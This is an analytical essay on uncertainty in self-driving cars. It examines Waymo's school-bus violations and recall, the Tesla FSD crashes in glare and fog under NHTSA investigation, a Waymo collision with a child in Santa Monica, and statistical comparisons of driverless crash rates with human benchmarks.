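*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), a later analysis of the crash, recommends that a car that has hit a pedestrian wait for remote confirmation before moving. Cruise's remote staff connected within about five seconds, when the car was already pulling over. One of them had seen the pedestrian land on the bonnet. A short wait would very probably have prevented the dragging if the person who answered understood the scene.

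### Stopped school buses

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop arm while children get on or off, and other traffic has to stop and wait. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car then crossed in front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and continued down the other side of the bus past the stop arm. The agency opened an investigation in October.

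According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, the company had programmed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. This caused no known trouble around stopped school buses until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted the intentions of other road users. With the new predictions, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car then drove on to get out of the way.

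In these cases the car had already slowed or stopped for the bus. It mispredicted what the bus would do, and a priority rule turned that mistake into a violation. A stopped bus with its lights flashing hardly behaves at random, so the uncertainty was epistemic. An attentive driver would have known that the bus was waiting for children, not for the car.

Between 5 and 17 November 2025, Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected cars so that they would prioritise remaining stopped for a school bus over clearing the way. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions linked to the fault. When Waymo announced the recall in December, it said the update had "meaningfully improved performance", according to Shepardson (2025), in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*.

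By late January 2026, the Austin school district had documented 23 illegal passes, some of them after the recall (Education Week, 2026). In November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query* into the later violations, which examines whether the recall's remedy worked. The query covers 2,895 Waymo cars (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

The query does not establish that the fix failed. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (St-Pierre, 2026). If so, later changes may have worked, although a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited.

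### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

*Remote assistance* means information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless car. The assistant does not steer or brake. In the Austin incident of 12 January 2026, an assistant wrongly told a waiting Waymo car that the bus's signals were not active. The car's software had at least treated the scene as uncertain and sought help, but the weak point was what happened after the assistant answered.

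Suppose the car's own estimate gives a 90% chance that the signals are active, and that assistants answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.95} \approx 0.32$$

A 32% chance is far too high to justify driving past a bus that may be loading children. A car that combined both pieces of evidence would wait or ask again, but one that treats the assistant's answer as fact repeats the mistake of passing a single best guess down the pipeline, this time a guess made by a person. The public documents do not explain how Waymo's software weighs an assistant's answer. In December, NHTSA had already asked the company in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) what criteria the car and the assistant use to decide whether to proceed.

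According to the NTSB, five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the assistant replied and the fifth behind the Waymo car. It was daylight and the weather was clear. An attentive driver who knew the law would have waited, but the Waymo car evidently did no worse than the average driver on that street that morning.

One morning's traffic is not a human benchmark, though. Comparing violation rates would require knowing how many stopped buses Waymo's cars met and how many they passed, and NHTSA asked for both numbers. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses, but the recall report does not give the figures. The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* list, updated in April 2026, still showed the Austin case as open.

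### Reducible in principle

In all three cases, the developers identified what had gone wrong within months and changed their software, as one would hope when the uncertainty is epistemic. But the school-bus problem began with an update meant to improve prediction. A new version can predict most road users better and still be worse around one kind of vehicle, so software updates do not always reduce a fleet's epistemic uncertainty.

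Several faults can also produce the same violation. Waymo's November 2025 fix changed the priority rule, but that would not stop an assistant from misreading a video. Developers who find one cause and see fewer violations may reasonably think they have solved the problem, until the remaining causes lead to more recorded violations. The public evidence does not yet show which causes account for the violations after the fix.

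Checking a fix also takes time. If a fleet wrongly passes one stopped bus in 1,000, its developers would need about 3,000 encounters without a violation to be 95% confident that an update had lowered the rate. Simulation can supply encounters faster, but they test the fix only if they reproduce whatever causes the failure, which in Austin would include the assistant's reply.

In Tempe, more data alone would probably have helped little, because the software discarded an object's history whenever its label changed. The fleet had already driven that road tens of thousands of times, and more examples of jaywalkers could not have made up for the fault. The engineers had to change the program's design, and sending test cars to places with more jaywalkers before they did so would only have put more people at risk.

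In the meantime, an operator can reduce the risk without reducing the uncertainty. School districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo not to offer rides while children were travelling to and from school. Keeping the cars off the road at those hours would prevent them from driving past school buses, but it would not provide any new data about the buses.

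## Investigations of blocked or degraded views

In Tempe, San Francisco and Atlanta, the sensors detected what mattered, but the software misinterpreted it. When low sun washes out a camera image or a tall vehicle hides a child, the software doesn't get the information it needs. The resulting uncertainty is usually aleatoric, and human drivers face it too. US investigators are examining how Tesla's driver-assistance system copes with glare, fog and dust, and why a driverless Waymo car hit a child who ran out from between two vehicles.

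### A death in low sun

Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system. It steers and brakes on city streets and highways, but Tesla has repeatedly said that drivers must be ready to intervene at all times (Krisher, 2024, *Fog, dust, and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes*).

Late one afternoon in November 2023, two vehicles collided on Interstate 17 in Arizona and blocked the left lane. According to ABC 17 News, a Toyota 4Runner stopped and two people got out to help with traffic control. A Tesla Model Y using FSD then hit the Toyota and one of the two people, a 71-year-old woman, who died at the scene. State police date the crash to 27 November and NHTSA dates it to 28 November. TTNews' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* calls hers the first known pedestrian death linked to Tesla's automation.

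The police did not charge the Tesla's driver, because the sun had been in the driver's eyes. They said glare had also contributed to the first collision. Video from the Tesla shows direct sunlight obscuring the road, according to Carscoops. An attentive person might therefore also have hit the woman, although a careful driver who loses sight of the road slows down, and the Tesla hit her at high speed.

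Low sun is a particular problem for driver assistance because it can blind both the camera and the driver who is meant to back it up. Suppose that in good light the software and the driver each miss a stopped vehicle one time in 100. If their misses are independent, both will miss it one time in 10,000. If glare blinds both at once on half of all occasions, both will miss it about half the time, and having the driver as a backup will prevent almost none of the software's misses.

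### From four crashes to nine

Tesla reported the Arizona crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened. In October 2024, NHTSA announced an inquiry, covering about 2.4 million vehicles, into that crash and three others in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). In March 2026, the agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which it must complete before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, 2026).

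The upgraded inquiry covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). One of the nine was fatal and another caused an injury. The agency is also reviewing six more recent incidents.

Nine is a small number for a system that Tesla's customers had used for nearly 10 billion miles by April 2026, according to MarketBeat's account of the company's earnings call, but it may be an undercount. Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, which the agency believes could have led to under-reporting. Drivers may also have taken over in time on many other occasions. To estimate a crash rate in glare or fog, investigators would need to know how far people had driven with FSD in those conditions, and no public figure exists.

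### A detector for blinded cameras

Until 2021, Tesla's cars used both cameras and radar. When the company began moving to cameras alone in mid-2021, it developed a *degradation detector*. This software is meant to estimate whether the cameras' view is still good enough for other parts of FSD to detect pedestrians and vehicles, and to warn the driver when it is not.

NHTSA limits its inquiry to conditions that the car's equipment cannot overcome, such as fog, dust or a low sun. Ordinary rain and darkness are excluded because wipers and headlights can deal with them.

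In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the detector failed to recognise common conditions that had impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings. In each of these, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

An alert at the last moment is almost useless. A car travelling at 70 miles per hour covers about 31 metres a second. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 117 metres to stop, so the alert has to come at least 3.7 seconds before the car would reach an obstacle. Even then, the driver has to brake without waiting to make out what is in the road.

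Tesla began developing an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the Arizona crash. Tesla estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. This does not mean that the update would have prevented those three, and the estimate implies that the other six would have happened anyway. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

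### When the software does not register the noise

Glare does the most damage when the software treats a blinded camera's output as if the view were clear. Suppose there is a 1-in-500 chance that something is blocking the lane ahead. In a clear view, the perception system finds such an obstacle 99% of the time. If it reports nothing, the chance of an obstacle falls to

$$\frac{0.002 \times 0.01}{0.002 \times 0.01 + 0.998} \approx 0.00002$$

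or about 1 in 50,000. In blinding glare, suppose the system finds the obstacle only 5% of the time. If it reports nothing, the chance is

$$\frac{0.002 \times 0.95}{0.002 \times 0.95 + 0.998} \approx 0.0019$$

or about 1 in 530, nearly what it was before the system looked. (Both sums ignore false alarms.) With a collision 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, a car should brake when the chance is above about 1 in 1,000. It should therefore drive on in the clear view and brake in the glare, although the perception system reported the same thing both times.

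If the degradation detector misses the glare, the software uses the first figure instead of the second and underestimates the danger by a factor of 95. The loss of the view is aleatoric, because no training can recover the person's outline once glare has swamped it. The failure to detect the glare is epistemic, because training the detector on more examples of blinded cameras could correct it.

The 1-in-500 chance is probably also too low for glare, because poor visibility makes obstacles more likely as well as harder to detect. In Arizona, the sun that obscured the Tesla's view had already contributed to a collision, and people were standing in the road because of that collision.

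On a fast road, slowing gradually as soon as sun glare degrades the view would be safer than braking hard, because the drivers behind also have the sun in their eyes. The software can only do this if it detects the glare early.

Some of the uncertainty that glare causes may be reducible. According to NHTSA, Tesla said in April 2025 that it had developed "direct photon-counting" and that this eliminates the degradation caused by glare. If the method recovers detail that earlier processing discarded, the sensor was already capturing that information and better software could use it. The method would probably help less in thick fog or dust, which scatter much of the light before it reaches the camera.

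### Cameras alone or several sensors

Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has defended the removal of radar by arguing that it lowered the signal-to-noise ratio and that people drive with their eyes. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that Tesla's engineers had advised against removing it. Krisher notes that nearly all the other companies developing self-driving cars use radar and laser sensors as well as cameras.

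Musk's first argument has some merit. When two sensors disagree, the software has to choose which one to use, and it can choose badly, as Cruise's did before its robotaxi ran into the back of a bus.

The second argument is weak in the conditions NHTSA is investigating. In Arizona, neither the Tesla's cameras nor its driver could see properly. But dazzled drivers can lower a visor, shade their eyes or slow down, so the comparison is fair only if a camera has some equivalent. Radar sends out its own radio waves, which sunlight does not drown out and which pass through fog and dust much better than visible light does.

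The public evidence doesn't show that radar would have saved the woman on Interstate 17. A person reflects radio waves weakly. The stopped Toyota would have returned a much stronger signal, but many driver-assistance systems discount stationary objects, because bridges and road signs produce similar echoes.

Tesla may have studied this question itself. It gave NHTSA a document entitled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to what Tesla knew about the limits of a camera-only system. The title could describe a finding, a proposal or something else. Tesla asked NHTSA in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) to keep its marked answers secret "in perpetuity", so outsiders cannot check its reasoning.

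On an April 2026 call, which Alvarez (2026) transcribes in *FULL TRANSCRIPT*, Musk said that the filings in NHTSA's inquiry referred to older vehicles and that Tesla had changed the cameras "some months ago". He also said that cars with Hardware 3 would need a new computer and new cameras to drive without supervision. He gave the computer's memory bandwidth as the main obstacle, so he was not admitting a problem with glare. According to Bloomberg's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026), Tesla installed Hardware 3 from early 2019 to early 2023, a period that covers the 2021 car in the Arizona crash. But NHTSA's inquiry extends to 2026 models, and changing the cameras on new cars does not help owners of older ones.

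### Alerts, false alarms and the driver's part

In 2024, NHTSA described the alleged defect as a failure "to react appropriately" to poor visibility. By 2026, it had narrowed the description to a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver. A system that gave a timely warning but kept its speed could avoid the defect as described in 2026, but hardly as described in 2024. The narrower description suits driver assistance, but it makes the quality of the warning critical.

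Tesla appears to have weakened that warning in 2024. An update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to the company dated 2 July. A driver squinting into the sun could easily miss a silent yellow message. Tesla may have had a good reason, such as drivers ignoring an alarm that sounded too often, and NHTSA has asked why it made the change.

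The agency also asks in the letter how Tesla trained two versions of the detector. It requests the size of each training set, the number of examples showing fog, glare or dust, the confidence threshold for an alert, and counts of correct alerts, false alarms and misses. The answers could help distinguish the possible causes. Few examples of glare would point to an epistemic gap that more data could fill. If there were plenty of examples and the threshold was high, that would suggest that the detector often registered the problem but Tesla had set it not to issue an alert.

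NHTSA has also asked Tesla about every update since April 2023 that reduced needless braking in poor visibility, and whether any changed how often the system missed real hazards. On the day it sent the letter, the agency closed a separate inquiry into unexpected braking by 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). That decision suggests Tesla has some room to make its cars more cautious, but it doesn't show how much, because the agency judged the needless braking that had already occurred, and a lower threshold for braking would cause more.

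Drivers also need to know that they are responsible for judging whether conditions are suitable for FSD. NHTSA wrote in *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) that drivers in the first four crashes may not have realised that they were responsible for choosing the operational design domain, which includes deciding when the light is too poor for FSD. Tesla's publicity has not made this clearer. The July 2026 letter quotes a Tesla post claiming that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by Musk claiming that it "can operate in all conditions". If the driver believes these claims and the detector gives no warning, nobody is checking whether the car should be driving itself.

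Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026. By early December, no reply, recall or decision to close the inquiry had been made public. The dead woman's daughter had sued Tesla, and the company had settled on undisclosed terms.

### A child between two vehicles

On the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. A large vehicle had hidden the girl until she was almost in the car's path, whereas Waymo's trouble with school buses came from misreading vehicles in plain view.

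NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account, draws on video from the Waymo car and from a school camera. On a clear, dry morning, the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left into 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing for a stop sign in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the fifth, on the side away from the Waymo car, and hurried across the road between that vehicle and the large SUV ahead of it, a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo car, which was travelling at 17 miles per hour, braked and hit her near its right headlight. She had come from its left, so she had almost made it across.

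According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety*, the software detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 to under 6 miles per hour before the impact. Waymo estimates that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour.

NHTSA described the scene differently when it opened its own inquiry five days after the collision. In its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), she ran from behind a double-parked SUV, with several other double-parked vehicles, other children and a crossing guard nearby. The NTSB describes a queue at a stop sign and mentions no double parking. In both accounts, an SUV hid her, but the NTSB's is probably more reliable on how the vehicles were standing, since its investigators had the video. The difference has some bearing on blame, because double-parked cars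 outside a school strongly suggest that children are getting out, while a queue at a stop sign could form anywhere. But the other children and the crossing guard, whose presence the NTSB's account does not contradict, were reason enough for caution.

The car hit her where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour, about 12 metres past the end of a 15 mph zone. It could have reached 17 mph by accelerating gently after leaving that zone, so the published figures do not show that it broke the lower limit. NHTSA is examining whether the car kept to posted limits.

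### What a slower approach would have changed

A car's stopping distance is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is its speed, $t$ the time before it starts to brake and $a$ its deceleration. Neither Waymo nor the NTSB has published $t$ or $a$ for this collision, so assume half a second and 7 metres per second squared. From 17 miles per hour, or 7.6 metres per second, the car travels 3.8 metres before braking and 4.1 metres while braking, a total of 7.9 metres. From 10 miles per hour it needs only 3.7 metres.

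On these assumptions, the car must have been about 7.4 metres from the girl when she appeared, since it slowed from 17 to 6 miles per hour before hitting her. Waymo's hypothetical attentive human driver, starting from the same distance and hitting her at 14 miles per hour, would have started braking about 0.8 seconds after she appeared, 0.3 seconds later than the software. The table shows what each would have done at lower speeds.

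| Approach speed | Software (brakes after 0.5 s) | Attentive person (brakes after 0.8 s) |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | Needs 7.9 m, hits her at 6 mph | Needs 10.2 m, hits her at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Needs 6.6 m, stops in time | Needs 8.6 m, hits her at 9 mph |
| 10 mph | Needs 3.7 m, stops in time | Needs 5.0 m, stops in time |

The attentive person would have stopped in time from any speed up to about 13 miles per hour. Approaching 4 miles per hour more slowly would therefore have more than made up for the slower response. Waymo's comparison leaves this out because its model of a human driver starts at the speed the software had chosen.

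The result for the software at 15 miles per hour hardly depends on the assumptions. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over every metre. The Waymo car slowed from 17 to 6 miles per hour before it reached the girl, so the square of its speed fell by 17² − 6², or 253. With the same braking, a car starting at any speed below √253, or about 15.9 miles per hour, would have stopped within the same distance. If the Waymo car had still been travelling at 15, the limit in the zone it had just left, it would very probably not have hit her.

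Caution would have cost little. Driving 200 metres past the school at 10 miles per hour takes 18 seconds longer than at 17.

### Whether the car should have expected her

NHTSA is asking whether the car should already have been going more slowly, given what its software could have worked out beforehand. That is harder to judge than naming a safe speed once the outcome is known.

In Axios' *Robot vs. human*, Koopman argues that a careful and competent driver would have avoided the need for a panic stop by adjusting to the chaos of school drop-off or taking another route. He points out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. Cummings wants Waymo to release its video, which might show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

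The decision rule for braking supports Koopman. Slowing from 17 to 10 miles per hour is much less of a nuisance than a needless emergency stop. If a needless stop has a loss of 1 and a collision has a loss of 1,000, the slowdown might have a loss of 0.01. Assuming the slowdown would prevent the collision, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a child running out is above 1 in 100,000. The chance is surely higher than that beside a line of cars outside a school at 8:30 in the morning.

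Waymo can fairly reply that its car was already travelling 8 miles per hour below the limit, and that many parents probably drive faster on the same street. Speed measurements outside the school at drop-off time would show whether they do, but neither agency has published any. Koopman's careful driver would have avoided her, but the average driver may well have hit her harder than the Waymo car did.

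The girl's position behind the Suburban was an aleatoric uncertainty, but a model can learn how often children run out near schools. If Waymo's software underestimated that risk, the failure was partly epistemic. But the software may have estimated the risk well and kept its speed because of how its designers weighed delay against danger, just as the simulated truck crossed at full speed because its rewards made the risk worthwhile. In that case, Waymo would need to change how the software weighs delay against danger, and more data about children would not help.

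Investigators could use the car's records to distinguish between these explanations if the records include the planner's predictions as the car passed the queue. NHTSA has said it will examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools during drop-off and pick-up. Neither agency appears to have published a conclusion.

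## Crash rates of driverless fleets and human drivers

The Santa Monica inquiries may establish whether one car should have slowed down, but they can't establish how often driverless cars hit people compared with human drivers. To measure that, researchers divide a fleet's crashes by the distance it has driven and compare the result with a *human benchmark*, an estimate of how often human drivers crash on comparable roads. So far, only Waymo has published enough mileage for a good comparison, and its fleet has had far fewer injury crashes than expected from its benchmark.

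### Building a human benchmark

Comparing crash rates can mislead badly when the rates count different kinds of crashes. The supplement to *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) lists 150 crashes by automated cars in California over 6 million miles in 2022, or 25 per million miles. It also lists 187,211 crashes by human drivers over 351 billion miles in 2019, or about 0.5 per million. The automated cars' rate is 47 times as high, but companies had to report any contact that caused damage, while the human figures cover only crashes that injured or killed someone. Abdel-Aty and Ding say that a direct comparison is not viable.

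Waymo says its analysts build a fairer benchmark from police-reported crashes and miles driven, using state records for the counties where its cars operate. They count only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways. They then adjust for where in each city the cars drive, because dense districts have more crashes. If human drivers had 4 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 1 in the suburbs, a fleet that did 80% of its driving downtown and the rest in the suburbs should be compared with a benchmark of 3.4, rather than the citywide average.

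NHTSA estimates that police records also miss 32% of injury crashes, so the analysts divide the police count by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. They don't make this correction for crashes that deploy an airbag or cause serious injury.

The human benchmark also has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a fleet's record counts each of its own vehicles that crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. According to Waymo, the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the first figure would make a fleet look about 1.8 times as dangerous as it is.

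Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of who was at fault, from the reports it must file with NHTSA. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data on human drivers don't count such vehicles either. This exclusion would hide any tendency of Waymo's cars to make other people crash into each other, for example by stopping unexpectedly.

A growing fleet can have more crashes even when its driving improves. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet expanded, while its crash rate per mile fell.

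### Waymo's record

The main peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 and sorts crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% below the human benchmark (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and crashes that deployed an airbag were 91% below it (76% to 98%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also below the benchmark by statistically significant amounts. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the pedestrian reduction as 92%.

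Kusano and colleagues found no type of crash in which Waymo did significantly worse than human drivers. This is weaker evidence for the rarer types, because a real increase could go undetected with so few crashes.

Waymo has since released figures every few months. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than the benchmark, over more than 220 million miles through March. In the next release, which covers 271.3 million miles through June 2026, that reduction was 95%. Injury crashes of any severity and crashes that deployed an airbag in any vehicle were each 82% below the benchmark.

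The table shows how many injury crashes of each main type Waymo would expect from human drivers over the same distance, and how many its cars had.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
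| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary, after an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The pedestrian row is the most direct test of the worry about missed pedestrians. It shows seven injury crashes in 271 million miles, or one per 39 million miles or so, presumably including the crash involving the girl in Santa Monica. If the benchmark of 93 is exact, the 95% interval around seven crashes implies a reduction of 84% to 97%. If the benchmark were twice as high as it should be, the reduction would still be about 85%.

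These figures are too coarse to show whether the cars do badly in particular situations. No row covers people in unusual clothing or half hidden by a van, and seven crashes are too few to divide further.

The smallest reduction is in front-to-rear crashes, which make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The row combines crashes in which the Waymo car hit another vehicle with those in which another driver hit the Waymo car, and these two types have very different implications for the software.

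### The insurers' study

Waymo runs the fleet, publishes the mileage and employs the researchers behind most of these results, so an outside analysis is useful. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provide one in *Rise of the machines*, a study for IIHS, a research body funded by insurers. They read the crash reports that driverless companies filed from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), 22% of 736 crashes on public roads met that standard.

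TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same places and years. Waymo's overall rate was 68% lower, and its injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost the same as in Waymo's own figures.

The method probably understates the difference between Waymo's crash rate and that of human drivers. Teoh and colleagues counted Waymo crashes that someone would have reported, but only those human crashes that were actually reported, and IIHS estimates that about half of all crashes go unreported. Waymo's sensors add to the bias because they are expensive, and a minor bump that breaks one can push the damage over the reporting threshold.

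In the study, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. In most of the remaining rear-end crashes, the Waymo car was therefore probably in front.

The rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own page gives a 90% reduction for San Francisco, but it counts injury crashes and covers a later, longer period. Streetsblog (2026) suggests that the 35% figure may simply reflect inconsistencies in what people report to the police. If few San Franciscans report minor crashes, the human rate there will look too low.

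The study is not fully independent of Waymo, because it uses the company's mileage data, the only source available, and the operators' own descriptions of crashes. These descriptions can be incomplete. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to classify the descriptions in companies' reports to NHTSA. Of 112 crashes in which an airbag deployed, the model classified 20 as too minor to report to the police because the descriptions didn't mention the airbag.

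Insurance claims offer another check, because people outside the company make them. Waymo cites research with the reinsurer Swiss Re that covers about 25 million miles. Property damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers, and bodily injury claims were 92% lower. Compared with drivers of newer cars (model years 2018 to 2021), the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the age of ordinary cars explains little of the gap. Waymo took part in this research too, but choosing a favourable definition of a crash could not by itself explain the low claims.

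### How much the benchmark matters

San Francisco strongly affects Waymo's overall result. The human benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix, so the city accounts for 54% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers with only 30% of the fleet's miles. Without San Francisco, the reduction in injury crashes falls from 82% to 73%.

The correction for unreported crashes also favors Waymo. Without it, the benchmark for all cities would fall from 3.77 to 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and the reduction would be 74%. Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ between cities, so a national correction could be too large in some and too small in others. The benchmark would have to be 5.6 times too high to eliminate the difference, and no adjustment in these calculations is nearly that large.

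The average driver is still an easy standard to beat, because the average includes impaired and distracted drivers. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so Waymo cannot calculate their crash rate. If they had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver, Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 64% below theirs. The crash rates suggest, but don't prove, that the fleet does better than many attentive drivers, not just the worst drivers.

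### Empty cars

Driverless cars sometimes travel empty, with no occupants who could be injured in a crash. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Jang found that 44% of driverless crashes with a passenger on board injured someone, compared with 14% of those with an empty car and 28% overall. Together, these differences explained about 42% of the apparent gap in severity between driverless and human crashes.

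If the same effect applies to Waymo, injury crashes would have been about 1.6 times as common with a passenger in every car, and the reduction would have been about 72% instead of 82%. This estimate is rough because Jang's figures include other companies and earlier years.

Waymo replies that its cars' airbags deploy even when no one is on board, and that crashes with an airbag deployment also fell by 82%. This is a good answer, and the pedestrian figures support it, because an empty car can injure a pedestrian as badly as an occupied one.

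Empty miles also matter to someone deciding whether to take a robotaxi instead of driving. If half of the fleet's miles are empty everywhere it operates, it drives about two miles for each mile with a passenger. The injury rate per passenger mile would then be about 1.34 per million, which is 64% below the human benchmark if people drive no empty miles of their own.

### Favourable conditions and remote help

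Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads the company has mapped in advance. None of its current cities gets much snow. The result therefore applies only to those places, but this doesn't make the comparison unfair, because the human benchmark comes from the same cities.

Adjusting for location doesn't account for the time of day or the weather. Crashes are more common late at night, and the annual mileage figures don't show when people drive. If Waymo's cars do a larger share of their driving at night than people do, the human benchmark is too low for them. But an operator can suspend its service in dangerous conditions, as Waymo did during the San Francisco power cut, while human drivers stay on the road and their crashes are included in the human count.

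The comparison excludes freeways. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026 after they repeatedly entered closed lanes. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) adds that one car tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Even a freeway crash rate would not have counted these incidents because they caused no collisions, although dangerous driving may continue for many miles before it causes harm.

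Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT who studies automated vehicles, told Sataua that the system is "highly automated" but relies on a lot of human support behind the scenes. Cummings makes a similar objection. This reliance hardly matters for passengers and pedestrians, because the crash rate measures the whole service, including its remote staff. It matters more for judging the learned software, because staff handle some of the uncertainty that the software cannot resolve. Remote help is too slow to explain why the cars hit so few people who step into the road, but it may have prevented errors at closed roads or broken traffic lights.

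Reimer also shares Koopman's concern that updates make old miles a poor guide to the current fleet's safety. Waymo answers that most of its miles are recent. Nearly a fifth of the 271 million came in the last three months covered. The reduction in injury crashes has also been stable. Jang cites an earlier Waymo study that found an 80% reduction over the first 7.1 million miles. A bad update could still raise the risk for weeks without visibly changing a total built up over years.

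### Too few miles to judge deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate count of deaths and says that its fleet has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. A short calculation shows why. Human drivers in the US had 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024. Over 220 million miles, a fleet with the same rate would expect

$$2.2 \times 1.19 \approx 2.6 \text{ deaths}$$

If deaths occur independently, the chance of having none is

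$$e^{-2.6} \approx 0.07$$

A fleet as deadly as the average human driver would have a 7% chance of driving 220 million miles without a death. Over 271 million miles, it would have 3.2 deaths on average and a 4% chance of none. The chance of no deaths falls to 5%, the usual threshold for statistical significance, at about 252 million miles.

Comparing a driverless fleet's death rate with that of human drivers takes the fewest miles when the fleet has had no deaths. One death would raise the required distance considerably, and a modest improvement is much harder to detect than a large one. A fleet with 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers would need to drive nearly 6 billion miles for an even chance of showing the difference.

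The national average is also a poor benchmark for a robotaxi. It includes motorcycles and heavy lorries, as well as freeways and fast rural roads, where a collision is much more likely to be fatal. City streets are slower but have more people on foot. If the right benchmark for Waymo's streets were half the national average, a fleet matching that rate would average 1.6 deaths over 271 million miles and have a 20% chance of none.

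The units are also mismatched in a way that has the opposite effect, making Waymo look worse by comparison. The national rate divides deaths by the miles driven by all vehicles, but many fatal crashes involve two or more vehicles. A count of deaths in every crash involving a Waymo car would include some caused entirely by the other driver, so a fair benchmark would count each fatal crash once for every vehicle in it.

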